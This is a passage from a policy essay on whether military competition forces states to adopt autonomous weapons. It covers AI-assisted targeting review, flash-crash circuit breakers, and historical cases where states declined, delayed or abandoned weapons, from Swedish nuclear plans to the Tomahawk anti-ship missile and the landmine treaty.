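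The evidence therefore supports the prediction that competition will spread autonomy, but it gives less support to the usual explanation, that people react too slowly. Both sides are moving towards machines that select targets, mainly because radio links fail and pilots are scarce. The cause matters for policy because a government can ease both problems while keeping people in the decision, but it cannot make people react ten times faster.

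### Approving a long list

AI-assisted targeting creates time pressure through the length of its lists, even when no single target is urgent.

The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's 2024 report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers believed about one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a target.

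A simple model shows why 20 seconds is so little. Suppose that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on one catches a mistake with probability

1 − e<sup>−*t*/5</sup>.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each proposal catch about six of the mistakes and approve the other 94. If they spend ten minutes on each, they catch about 86 and approve 14. These numbers are invented, but any model in which checking takes time gives a similar pattern.

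The careful review would take 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. That is a small staff for a force that can make 1,000 attacks in a day, as the United States reportedly did at the start of its war in Iran. Extra reviewers could not stop a missile two seconds from a ship, but they could relieve most of the pressure here. If a headquarters does not provide them, its own priorities are more to blame than the speed of war.

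Advocates of fast targeting reasonably reply that destroying 1,000 launchers and radars on the first day of a war may save many lives, and that trained analysts with the right security clearances are scarce. Adding reviewers also helps only if they have information that the software lacks. The US military's Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, which links sensors and headquarters across its services, is explicitly meant to shorten the time from detection to attack. In the Oxford Political Review, Mohammed suggests deliberately delaying the riskiest decisions and having independent teams challenge the software's recommendations. She also points out that a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect this kind of targeting, because a person formally approves every attack.

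A required delay would work for targets that will still be there in an hour but poorly for a moving launcher, so a sensible rule would depend on how quickly the target could escape or do harm. Officers would then have an incentive to describe more targets as urgent, so somebody would also need to check those claims of urgency.

### What stock markets did about speed

Trading firms handed decisions to fast machines before armies did, and have already faced the consequences. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9 per cent below its opening level, and regained most of the loss within half an hour.

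The two US regulators that investigated traced much of the fall to a feedback loop. An investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate tied to trading volume. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Later researchers disputed how much blame the fund deserved, and prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day.

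An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some sold for a single cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a sharp move. A 7 per cent fall in the main index now stops the whole American market for 15 minutes, which gives people time to look at what is happening. These halts happened four times in March 2020.

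One exchange, IEX, went further and slowed everybody down. It sends orders through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay is too short for a human to use, but it protects slower traders by giving the exchange time to update its prices before faster traders can exploit the old ones.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why traders would not slow down on their own. The economists studied brief price gaps between two investments that follow the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, traders bought faster equipment, and the time a typical gap lasted fell from 97 to 7 thousandths of a second. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so traders spent more to compete for the same prize. The economists proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them in batches many times a second,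 which would make a tiny lead worth much less.

Scharre's "flash war" would be a similar loop between militaries. Leys adds that one side's weapons might fire first because of a fault, or because their software adopted a strategy its commanders did not foresee. Experience with older systems might not help, since each side keeps replacing its software.

But the remedies depend on a regulator that states do not have. An exchange can stop every trader at the same instant, so nobody loses by stopping, and it can cancel trades afterward. Regulators can inspect each firm's records, fine violators, and exclude them from the market. Firms compete, but they also want the market to open again tomorrow. In a war, nobody can halt both sides at once or reverse the sinking of a ship. Each side hides its software from the other, and may want the other's system to fail.

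A military can still put circuit breakers in its own weapons, such as a limit on how many shots a battery may fire before a person must approve more. That would be wise where crews can survive a pause, as Patriot crews usually could in 2003, when they faced few real missiles. It could be fatal in the last seconds of defending a ship, because an enemy who knew the limit could launch enough missiles to exceed it.

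## Weapons that states declined, delayed or gave up

Some governments have turned down useful weapons, which should be rare if competition makes states adopt whatever works. Others have delayed, limited or reversed the adoption of such weapons. All of these decisions count as restraint if the weapon appeared militarily useful at the time. The seven cases below are well known because somebody held back or is said to have done so, so they can show what restraint looks like and what caused it, but not how often it happens.

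| Weapon | What it promised | What rivals had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Destroying an invasion force | Soviet nuclear weapons | Sweden postponed a decision from 1956 and renounced them in 1968 |
| Project Pluto, a US nuclear-powered cruise missile | Almost unlimited range at low altitude | Soviet long-range missiles | The US cancelled it in 1964 |
| Blinding lasers | Disabling soldiers from kilometres away | A Chinese model on sale in 1995 | States banned their use in 1995 |
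| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Effective soldiers after brief training | No serious military rival after 1615 | Rulers restricted guns but did not abolish them |
| Poison gas in the Second World War | Slowing troops and contaminating ground | Large stocks on both sides | The main powers in Europe did not use it in battle |
| US biological weapons | Causing disease over a huge area | A Soviet programme of unknown size | The US ended its programme in 1969 |
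| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Sinking ships far beyond the horizon | Soviet missiles that aircraft helped to guide | The US Navy withdrew it in 1994 |

### Nuclear weapons and the Swedish programme

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The proportion abandoned depends on what counts as a programme. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 launched a programme and ten obtained weapons they could deliver. Two thirds of the countries that explored nuclear weapons therefore did not obtain deliverable ones, compared with only seven of the 17 that launched a programme. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes, which would make it six of 16.) South Africa, one of the ten, later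 dismantled its weapons.

Governments may find it easier to stop before they have committed money and people to a programme. But the count alone is not enough to establish this, because governments that never launched a programme may have wanted the bomb less from the start.

Sweden's nuclear weapons programme went unusually far before it stopped. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), military leaders asked for a study of nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. From 1949, the defence research agency and a state-controlled energy company worked together on a programme that could produce both electricity and plutonium. By 1955, the agency had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium. Its scientists planned an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading force.

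Sweden belonged to no alliance, and the Soviet Union, just across the Baltic, had nuclear weapons. In 1954, the Swedish commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb to fight off an invasion and perhaps deter one. The Conservative Party agreed. Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister, also favoured it at first, but his party was split. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, became one of the bomb's strongest opponents.

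Erlander dealt with the split by postponing the decision. In 1956, he persuaded his party's board to wait two years, arguing that the government knew too little about the technology and that a Swedish bomb could complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers. The delay gave opponents time to campaign and supporters time to prepare. In 1958, parliament funded research into protecting Sweden from nuclear attack. Under that label, the defence agency also studied how to design a bomb and what it would cost.

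The delay helped the opponents. Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959, while churches, unions and peace groups campaigned against the bomb. In 1957, 40 per cent of the public supported a Swedish bomb and 36 per cent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 per cent and opposition had risen to 69 per cent.

Sweden's armed forces also lost enthusiasm for the bomb, partly because of money. The army and navy expected most of the nuclear budget to go to the air force, and the air force feared that paying for the bomb would mean giving up a new fighter aircraft. Planners had noticed, too, that the Kennedy administration was relying less on massive nuclear retaliation. In 1965, the commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for research funds.

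The United States made it harder for Sweden to pursue a nuclear bomb, and did so without threats. Swedish engineers had chosen heavy-water reactors because these could run on natural uranium, which Sweden had, and were a good source of plutonium for weapons. At the end of the 1950s, the US cut the price of enriched uranium for light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is a poorer source of weapons material. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for bombs. Light-water reactors became the cheaper way to make electricity, so a separate weapons programme would have had to bear more of its own costs. Sweden also wanted American missile technology, which gave the US further influence.

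American protection may have mattered too. A 1960 US National Security Council document said that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government this, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear deterrent covered Sweden.

In 1961, Prime Minister Tage Erlander told his foreign minister that he now thought the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state on 19 August 1968. It still lacked a plant to extract plutonium, a secure supply of heavy water and a finished delivery system, but Jonter (2010) estimates in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years.

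Jonter attributes the outcome to public opposition, the conflict with civilian nuclear power, American pressure and stronger international norms, and he doubts it would have happened without Erlander's political skill. Dafoe's theory predicts that sheltered states will find it easiest to hold back, so it could give more weight to the assumed American protection. The two explanations are compatible, since protection could have made restraint less risky while domestic politics determined whether Sweden chose it.

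Some Swedes are now less certain of that protection, even though Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Johan Wennstrom, a columnist who wants to revive the old programme, reports in The Spectator that the newspaper Dagens Nyheter has called for a national discussion of nuclear weapons, including a possible Nordic deterrent.

### Project Pluto

A ramjet has no compressor, because its own speed forces air into the engine. An ordinary ramjet burns fuel to heat the air and produce thrust. Project Pluto heated the air with a nuclear reactor instead, so a missile could fly for as long as its parts survived the heat and radiation.

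Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) described a missile that could fly at three times the speed of sound, 150 metres above the ground, for at least 24 hours. It could carry more than 20 tonnes of nuclear weapons, and its operators could recall it or give it new instructions in flight. The magazine estimated that 100 such missiles would cost less than $1 billion and match the striking power of 60 Polaris submarines. These estimates were probably optimistic, because an association that supports the Air Force publishes the magazine and the missile had never flown.

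The reactor, at least, worked, running at full power in the Nevada desert on 22 May 1964. Its engineers had to use a brittle ceramic that could survive hot air and violent shaking. Theodore Merkle, who led the technical work, had said in 1958 that the country already knew enough to build the engine, and that the question was "do you want it or not?"

The Pentagon did not want Pluto enough to order a missile. The Soviet Union had long-range missiles and air defences, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought American ballistic missiles and submarines would remain invulnerable for many years. His officials preferred to keep studying Pluto for about $20 million a year. Its supporters in Congress considered that wasteful after nearly ten years and $200 million. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy cut money for further ground work to force the Pentagon to choose between flight tests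 and cancellation. The House Appropriations Committee then argued that the successful reactor test was a reason to stop, since no military service had asked for a missile that would use the reactor. The committee left $1 million to put the project into storage, and the government cancelled Pluto in July.

Accounts differ on why the US gave up the missile. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* cites the success of ballistic missiles, which arrived faster and could not be stopped by any defence, and the danger to allied countries along the route, where the shock wave from the missile's low, supersonic flight could have killed people on the ground. Chapman University's *Project Pluto Memorabilia* (2021) adds that the Defense and State Departments judged the weapon "too provocative". The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* cites the expense and the unanswered question of what would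 happen if a missile went out of control. Maas includes nuclear ramjets among the projects that the US gave up because of risks and treaty commitments.

The reports from 1964 best support redundancy as the explanation for refusing the missile, because Congress and the Pentagon were arguing about whether the military needed it. Risk and provocation probably made it easier to refuse a weapon that duplicated existing ones. Without ballistic missiles, the same risks might not have been enough reason to refuse it.

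A change in defences could therefore revive interest in nuclear-powered cruise missiles. In October 2025, Russia announced that its own, the Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres. Russian leaders presented it as a way around American missile defences, which hardly existed when the US cancelled Pluto.

### Blinding lasers

A fairly weak laser can destroy a person's sight because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny part of the retina. Binoculars and gunsights collect more of the light and make the injury worse. By the early 1990s, a portable laser weapon could disable gunners, observers and pilots. Its beam travelled at the speed of light, and soldiers did not have to allow for wind or gravity when aiming it.

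The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to attack enemy optics, which critics said could blind people up to about a kilometre away. In 1995, a Chinese company offered a larger laser for sale at an arms fair, which it said could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. The United States therefore had a rival with a similar weapon, one of the conditions that should make restraint difficult.

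Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts. Human Rights Watch publicised the American laser programmes in 1995. That September, the US defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October, the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser system, and states meeting in Vienna adopted a ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they now discuss autonomous weapons.

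The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or damage sensors, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) cites this narrow scope as an important reason for the ban's success. Armies could still use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and achieve much of the same effect in battle.

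CNAS also sees no clear reason to treat permanent blindness as a worse fate than death. Supporters of the ban answered that a soldier usually recovers from a wound or dies, while medicine could do almost nothing for a burnt retina. They also warned that criminals and terrorists would buy such a cheap weapon. Rich armies had a selfish reason to listen, because they depended heavily on pilots and optical sights.

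The moral objection and the military calculation therefore both counted against the weapon, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, the case shows that states can agree to ban a weapon when a prototype is close to production and a competitor is already selling its own version. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check, because a drone strike causes the same wounds whether or not a person chose the target, whereas doctors can recognise an eye injury from a laser.

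### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a century of civil war. A peasant could learn to fire one far sooner than master a bow, and its bullet could pierce armour at short range. Japanese smiths soon produced guns in large numbers, and warlords such as Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to win battles. Tokugawa Ieyasu, who founded the dynasty that ruled from 1603 to 1868, also bought them eagerly.

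The American writer Noel Perrin made the later decline of these guns famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that Japan had deliberately returned to the sword, and that this proved a society can give up a military technology it has adopted. He attributed the change to the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a commoner kill a trained warrior at a distance, the sword's great symbolic value, and the distrust of foreign ideas among Japan's rulers. The government brought gunsmiths under its control in the early 1600s and then ordered fewer and fewer guns.

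Historians of Japan have objected to almost every part of this story except the fall in production. Conrad Totman, in an early review of the book, thought Perrin had mistaken the effects of peace for a rejection of guns. The Tokugawa destroyed their last major domestic rival in 1615, and no foreign army tried to invade for more than two centuries. A government in that position needs few new weapons of any kind. Lords still kept guns and units of gunners, and the government used firearms against the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38.

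Guns also remained part of ordinary life. In "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009), the historian David Howell describes villages where farmers used them to drive away or shoot animals that damaged their crops. The authorities registered and licensed these guns, which gave them control over who could use one and for what purpose, and in 1687 they conducted a survey to find out who had them. Maas's description of a 250-year "firearms ban" is therefore wrong, and saying without qualification that Japan turned away from firearms is misleading.

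Japan did stop improving its guns. Its soldiers still carried matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, long after European armies had replaced theirs. The shogunate's wish to keep potential rebels weak may have contributed, as Perrin's critics can accept, but the lack of an enemy explains more. News of China's defeat by Britain in the First Opium War alarmed Japanese officials, and in 1841, 12 years before American warships arrived, the gunnery expert Takashima Shuhan demonstrated Western methods near the capital.

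This makes Japan weaker evidence for both sides of the argument about inevitability. Perrin's admirers can no longer use it as their best example of a country that renounced a decisive weapon for cultural reasons. It is also a somewhat less dramatic example for Dafoe of a society that defied competition until foreigners forced it to stop, although Japan's response to the Opium War fits his idea that governments adapt in anticipation. The case is better evidence that military technology can stop advancing for generations when nobody is fighting.

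### Poison gas in the Second World War

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million. Armies soon issued masks, so gas rarely decided a battle, but it remained useful. As CNAS points out, even the threat of gas makes soldiers fight in protective gear, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. Mustard gas also burns the skin and can contaminate ground for days.

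The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but many members reserved the right to retaliate, and the United States and Japan had not ratified it. The main powers entered the Second World War with gas or soon produced it in quantity. Germany also had tabun, a nerve agent that could kill in minutes and that the Allies did not know about, and eventually made about 12,000 tonnes of it.

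Several leaders wanted to use these stocks. In 1940, British commanders planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded" study of gas attacks on Germany. They replied that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at once. American planners considered using gas against Japanese island defences, and some Nazi leaders urged Hitler to use nerve gas when Germany was losing the war.

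None of these proposals led to a gas attack between the main powers in Europe. This restraint applied only to the battlefield, and only to some enemies. The Nazis murdered more than a million people with gas in extermination camps. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which suggests that fear of retaliation contributed to the restraint in Europe.

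Fear could restrain a government even when the fear was mistaken. In 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, since much of the underlying chemistry was public. The Allies had none, but overestimating them gave Germany a reason not to use gas first, because it thought it could not bear the retaliation. In the case discussed earlier, overestimating a rival gave a government a reason to delegate decisions to machines. A rival's weapon creates pressure to own a similar one, but it may also create pressure not to use it.

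Historians disagree about whether deterrence alone explains the outcome. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), emphasises military organisations, in which most officers disliked gas because it complicated movement and did not suit their plans for fighting. They therefore neglected it and were never quite ready to start using it. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that because of a long-standing stigma, using gas seemed to need a special justification that using other terrible weapons did not.

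Germany also had practical reasons not to use gas. Its army relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were difficult to protect, and by 1944 Allied bombers could have dropped far more gas on German cities than Germany could have delivered in return. There is little evidence for the popular explanation that Hitler's own injury from gas in 1918 influenced his decision.

These causes reinforced one another. Officers who expected never to use gas did not train for it, which made retaliation more frightening. Churchill's exchange with his chiefs is the clearest example of a leader who rejected the moral objection to gas but still held back, because his chiefs advised against it on military grounds.

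### The US biological weapons programme

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War and continued for a quarter of a century. By the late 1960s, it could produce the agents of anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases. In tests over the Pacific, aircraft released agents upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys. The results suggested that one aircraft could make people ill across more than 2,000 square kilometres, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a nuclear weapon.

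President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, even though the Army's chemical and biological specialists wanted to keep the American programme and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted at least to keep the option of retaliating in kind. American intelligence agencies also believed that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but knew little about its size. Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

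Jonathan Tucker's "A Farewell to Germs" (2002) reconstructs the decision from declassified papers and interviews. Public anger was part of the background. In March 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. In the spring of 1969, Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the whole policy.

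The review found that biological weapons were a poor fit for American strategy. They took days to work, depended on the weather and might infect the wrong people. The US already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the US would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against it.

Some of the scientists who opposed the programme made an argument that applied even if the weapons worked. The biologist Matthew Meselson warned that American research on biological weapons was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States had the most to lose if such weapons spread, because germs could cancel the advantage its expensive forces gave it. Cheap autonomous drones could pose a similar problem for a rich military, though companies and armies around the world are already making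 the parts.

Historians can therefore reasonably disagree about how much Nixon gave up. Those who emphasise the official doubts can say he discarded a weapon with no clear use, but the Pacific tests also support calling the decision a real sacrifice, or at least a bet that others would learn less if America stopped. The decision was also politically attractive, because Nixon won credit for disarmament while keeping chemical weapons for retaliation and leaving tear gas and herbicides available for Vietnam.

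President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty or for proof that the Soviet Union would follow. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 international ban while secretly expanding its own programme. Nuclear deterrence had made the American decision relatively safe even if a rival cheated, but a state that gives up its main defence against drones may not have that protection.

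### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The closest case to today's argument about AI autonomy is the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which chose its own target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists it among the few weapons that have had a human out of the loop. The US Navy had the missile for 12 years and never fired it in combat.

Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy in the early 1970s, wanted a long-range missile that would fit into a submarine's torpedo tube. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines the next year. It carried a 1,000-pound warhead and could strike ships about 450 kilometres away, compared with about 125 kilometres for the Navy's other anti-ship missile, the Harpoon.

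The missile could fly farther than any ship could detect a target with its own sensors. The Naval Submarine League puts the sensor horizon of a large warship at about 55 kilometres, and that of a submarine at less than 20. Somebody else had to find the target, which could keep moving while the report reached the ship and the missile flew out. If the missile found nothing on arrival, it searched the area that the target could have reached at full speed, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021).

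That area grows quickly. If a ship can travel at speed *v* and its last reported position is *t* hours old, it may be anywhere within a circle of area

π(*vt*)<sup>2</sup>.

The missile took about half an hour to fly 450 kilometres. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a hobbyist's history that draws on the work of the naval analyst Norman Friedman, reports that the Navy usually got data from sensor to ship in less than an hour, down from several hours in the early 1970s. The table assumes a target that can travel at 55 kilometres an hour and, purely for illustration, one other ship in every 5,000 square kilometres of sea. Doubling the delay makes the area where the target could be four times as large.

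| Age of the target's position when the missile arrives | Search radius | Search area | Other ships expected inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (an hour's delay, then the flight) | 83 km | 21,400 km² | 4.3 |
| 30 minutes (the flight alone) | 28 km | 2,400 km² | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes (an update during the flight) | 5 km | 66 km² | 0.01 |

With old data, the missile would probably have encountered several ships that nobody meant to attack, and it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel. Its designers added a receiver that looked for the radar signals of particular enemy ships, but this helped only if the target had its radar on. Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s in which the Navy fired 139 missiles. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the intended target, but only 17 missiles did. Another 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ones. About one hit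 in ten was on a neutral ship, though this share would depend heavily on how crowded the simulated sea was.

Officers noticed the problem at the time. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), Commander Cuccias asked whether the Navy had spent millions of dollars on a missile that it could not use at sea. He recalled that British warships fighting the German battleship *Bismarck* in 1941 trained their guns on a US Coast Guard cutter and recognised it only at the last moment. He proposed sending a drone ahead to find and look at the target before launching a missile. The whole operation would have taken about nine hours.

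Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer who trained on the missile, told Scharre for *Army of None* that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Commanders might have accepted the risk of sinking a merchant ship in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to get permission to fire in any smaller conflict. McGrath also disliked the waste, because a missile that found no target was lost, and a captain with only a few expensive missiles might need them the next day.

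The Soviet Navy also had long-range anti-ship missiles, but it used aircraft to find targets and send the missiles updates after launch. American submarines avoided such communication because it could reveal their position. The two navies therefore reached similar ranges by different methods, and the United States chose a more autonomous missile partly because of how its submarines operated.

The Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 and converted its stock to attack targets on land. It had far less need to sink distant warships once the Soviet fleet was gone, and the land-attack version had become popular after the 1991 Gulf War. The evidence supports two motives, doubt about what the missile would hit and the loss of its main target, but doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone. According to Naval Gazing, some people had still valued the missile because the constant threat of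 attack from beyond the horizon would have worried Soviet crews.

The same doubt stopped a later weapon during testing, when the Soviet threat was no longer a factor. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small flying munition developed after the Gulf War to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could search about 160 square kilometres and attack anything that matched its target library. Work reports that it passed its tests, but that Pentagon leaders refused to field it because they feared it would hit the wrong things. A data link could have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and a signal that an enemy might attack. By contrast, Work considers the risk extremely low for an American mine that launched torpedoes at submarines, since there were no civilian objects for it to find deep underwater.

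In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found only one flying munition in service, the Israeli Harpy, that searched a wide area and chose its own targets. At least 30 countries had or were developing human-supervised automatic defences. Militaries had widely accepted autonomy for defending against attacks that left no time to think, but had hardly accepted it as a substitute for knowing what was in the target area.

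When Scharre asked McGrath what he most wanted in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over more autonomy. The Navy later took that approach. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, recorded a plan to develop a new anti-ship Tomahawk from 2017. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* describes the new version as a missile that already has a link, with a target-seeking sensor added. The design restores the lost range and lets people send the missile newer information.

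Jamming could take that information away again. Drones also weaken McGrath's objection about waste, because a reusable drone that finds no target can fly home, and losing a cheap one matters little. Better recognition software could reduce the danger to merchant ships. The US Navy's decision to give up its autonomous missile is good evidence that commanders will refuse a weapon they do not trust. It is weaker evidence that they will keep refusing, because the conditions behind that decision have since changed.

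## Limits that failed, and what the record shows

Governments have often agreed to limit a weapon and then broken the agreement, or left it when a threat grew. CNAS calls arms control "the exception rather than the rule". The failures help explain the successes, because a factor present in both cannot be the whole reason a limit held.

### Submarines and merchant ships

An old rule of naval war let a warship sink an enemy merchant ship only after moving the passengers and crew to safety. Surface ships could usually obey it, but a submarine had no room for another ship's crew. It also had to surface to give a warning, which meant giving up concealment, its main advantage, and exposing itself to even a small gun. In the First World War, Britain made surfacing more dangerous by arming many merchant ships and disguising some warships as freighters.

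Germany began sinking ships around Britain without warning in February 1915. It restricted these attacks after American protests over the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*, which killed nearly 1,200 people, but lifted the restrictions in February 1917. The United States entered the war two months later.

Britain proposed abolishing submarines after the First World War, but the other naval powers refused. They kept the old rule instead. In 1936 they confirmed that it applied to submarines, and Germany joined them within weeks. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia*, apparently because its captain mistook her for an armed ship. Germany removed its remaining restrictions step by step over the following year. The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, ordered it against Japan within hours of the attack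 on Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rule, but did not base his sentence on it, partly because American submarines had done the same in the Pacific.

### Bombing cities

In 1899, before aeroplanes existed, states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Many states renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany and France did not. In August 1914, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Lawyers drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them.

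When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, provided their opponents also held back. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little to retaliate. Hitler was more careful with Britain, and CNAS attributes this to his fear of retaliation.

This restraint lasted less than a year. In May 1940, German bombers killed nearly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain began attacking oil plants and railways in German industrial cities, mostly at night. A British study the next year found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had hit their target had come within eight kilometres of it. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin the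 next night, and in September Germany began months of raids on London, each government believing that it was answering the other.

A simple calculation shows how much damage such mistakes can do. Suppose that each month of a war brings a 5 per cent chance of an incident that looks like a deliberate breach, and that the limit collapses after the first one. The limit's chance of lasting three years is 0.95<sup>36</sup>, or about 16 per cent. If both sides overlook two incidents and abandon it only after the third, the chance rises to 73 per cent. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a limit needs some tolerance for error. Governments find it hard to tolerate an error that has killed people in their capital. A limit on autonomous weapons would face the same problem, because a software fault could look like a deliberate breach.

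### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 clearly banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. But it provided for no inspections, and a state that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became the centre of a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme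 in 1992.

Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, after touring American sites and finding them abandoned. The United States had stopped, but for two decades it had no way to prove this to people like Alibek.

### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, without a human approving the attack at that moment. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning such mines, and for years it seemed to be a great success. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty influenced some countries that stayed out. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the United States stopped producing the mines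 and, before sending some to Ukraine in 2024, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

Five members have now left the treaty banning landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, the three Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026. The treaty had 162 members in early December 2026.

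Some of the five are preparing to make mines again. Finland, which destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012, plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). Poland intends to produce mines for the first time since the Cold War, and its prime minister has said it could mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026). The Baltic states plan to lay theirs only if fighting starts.

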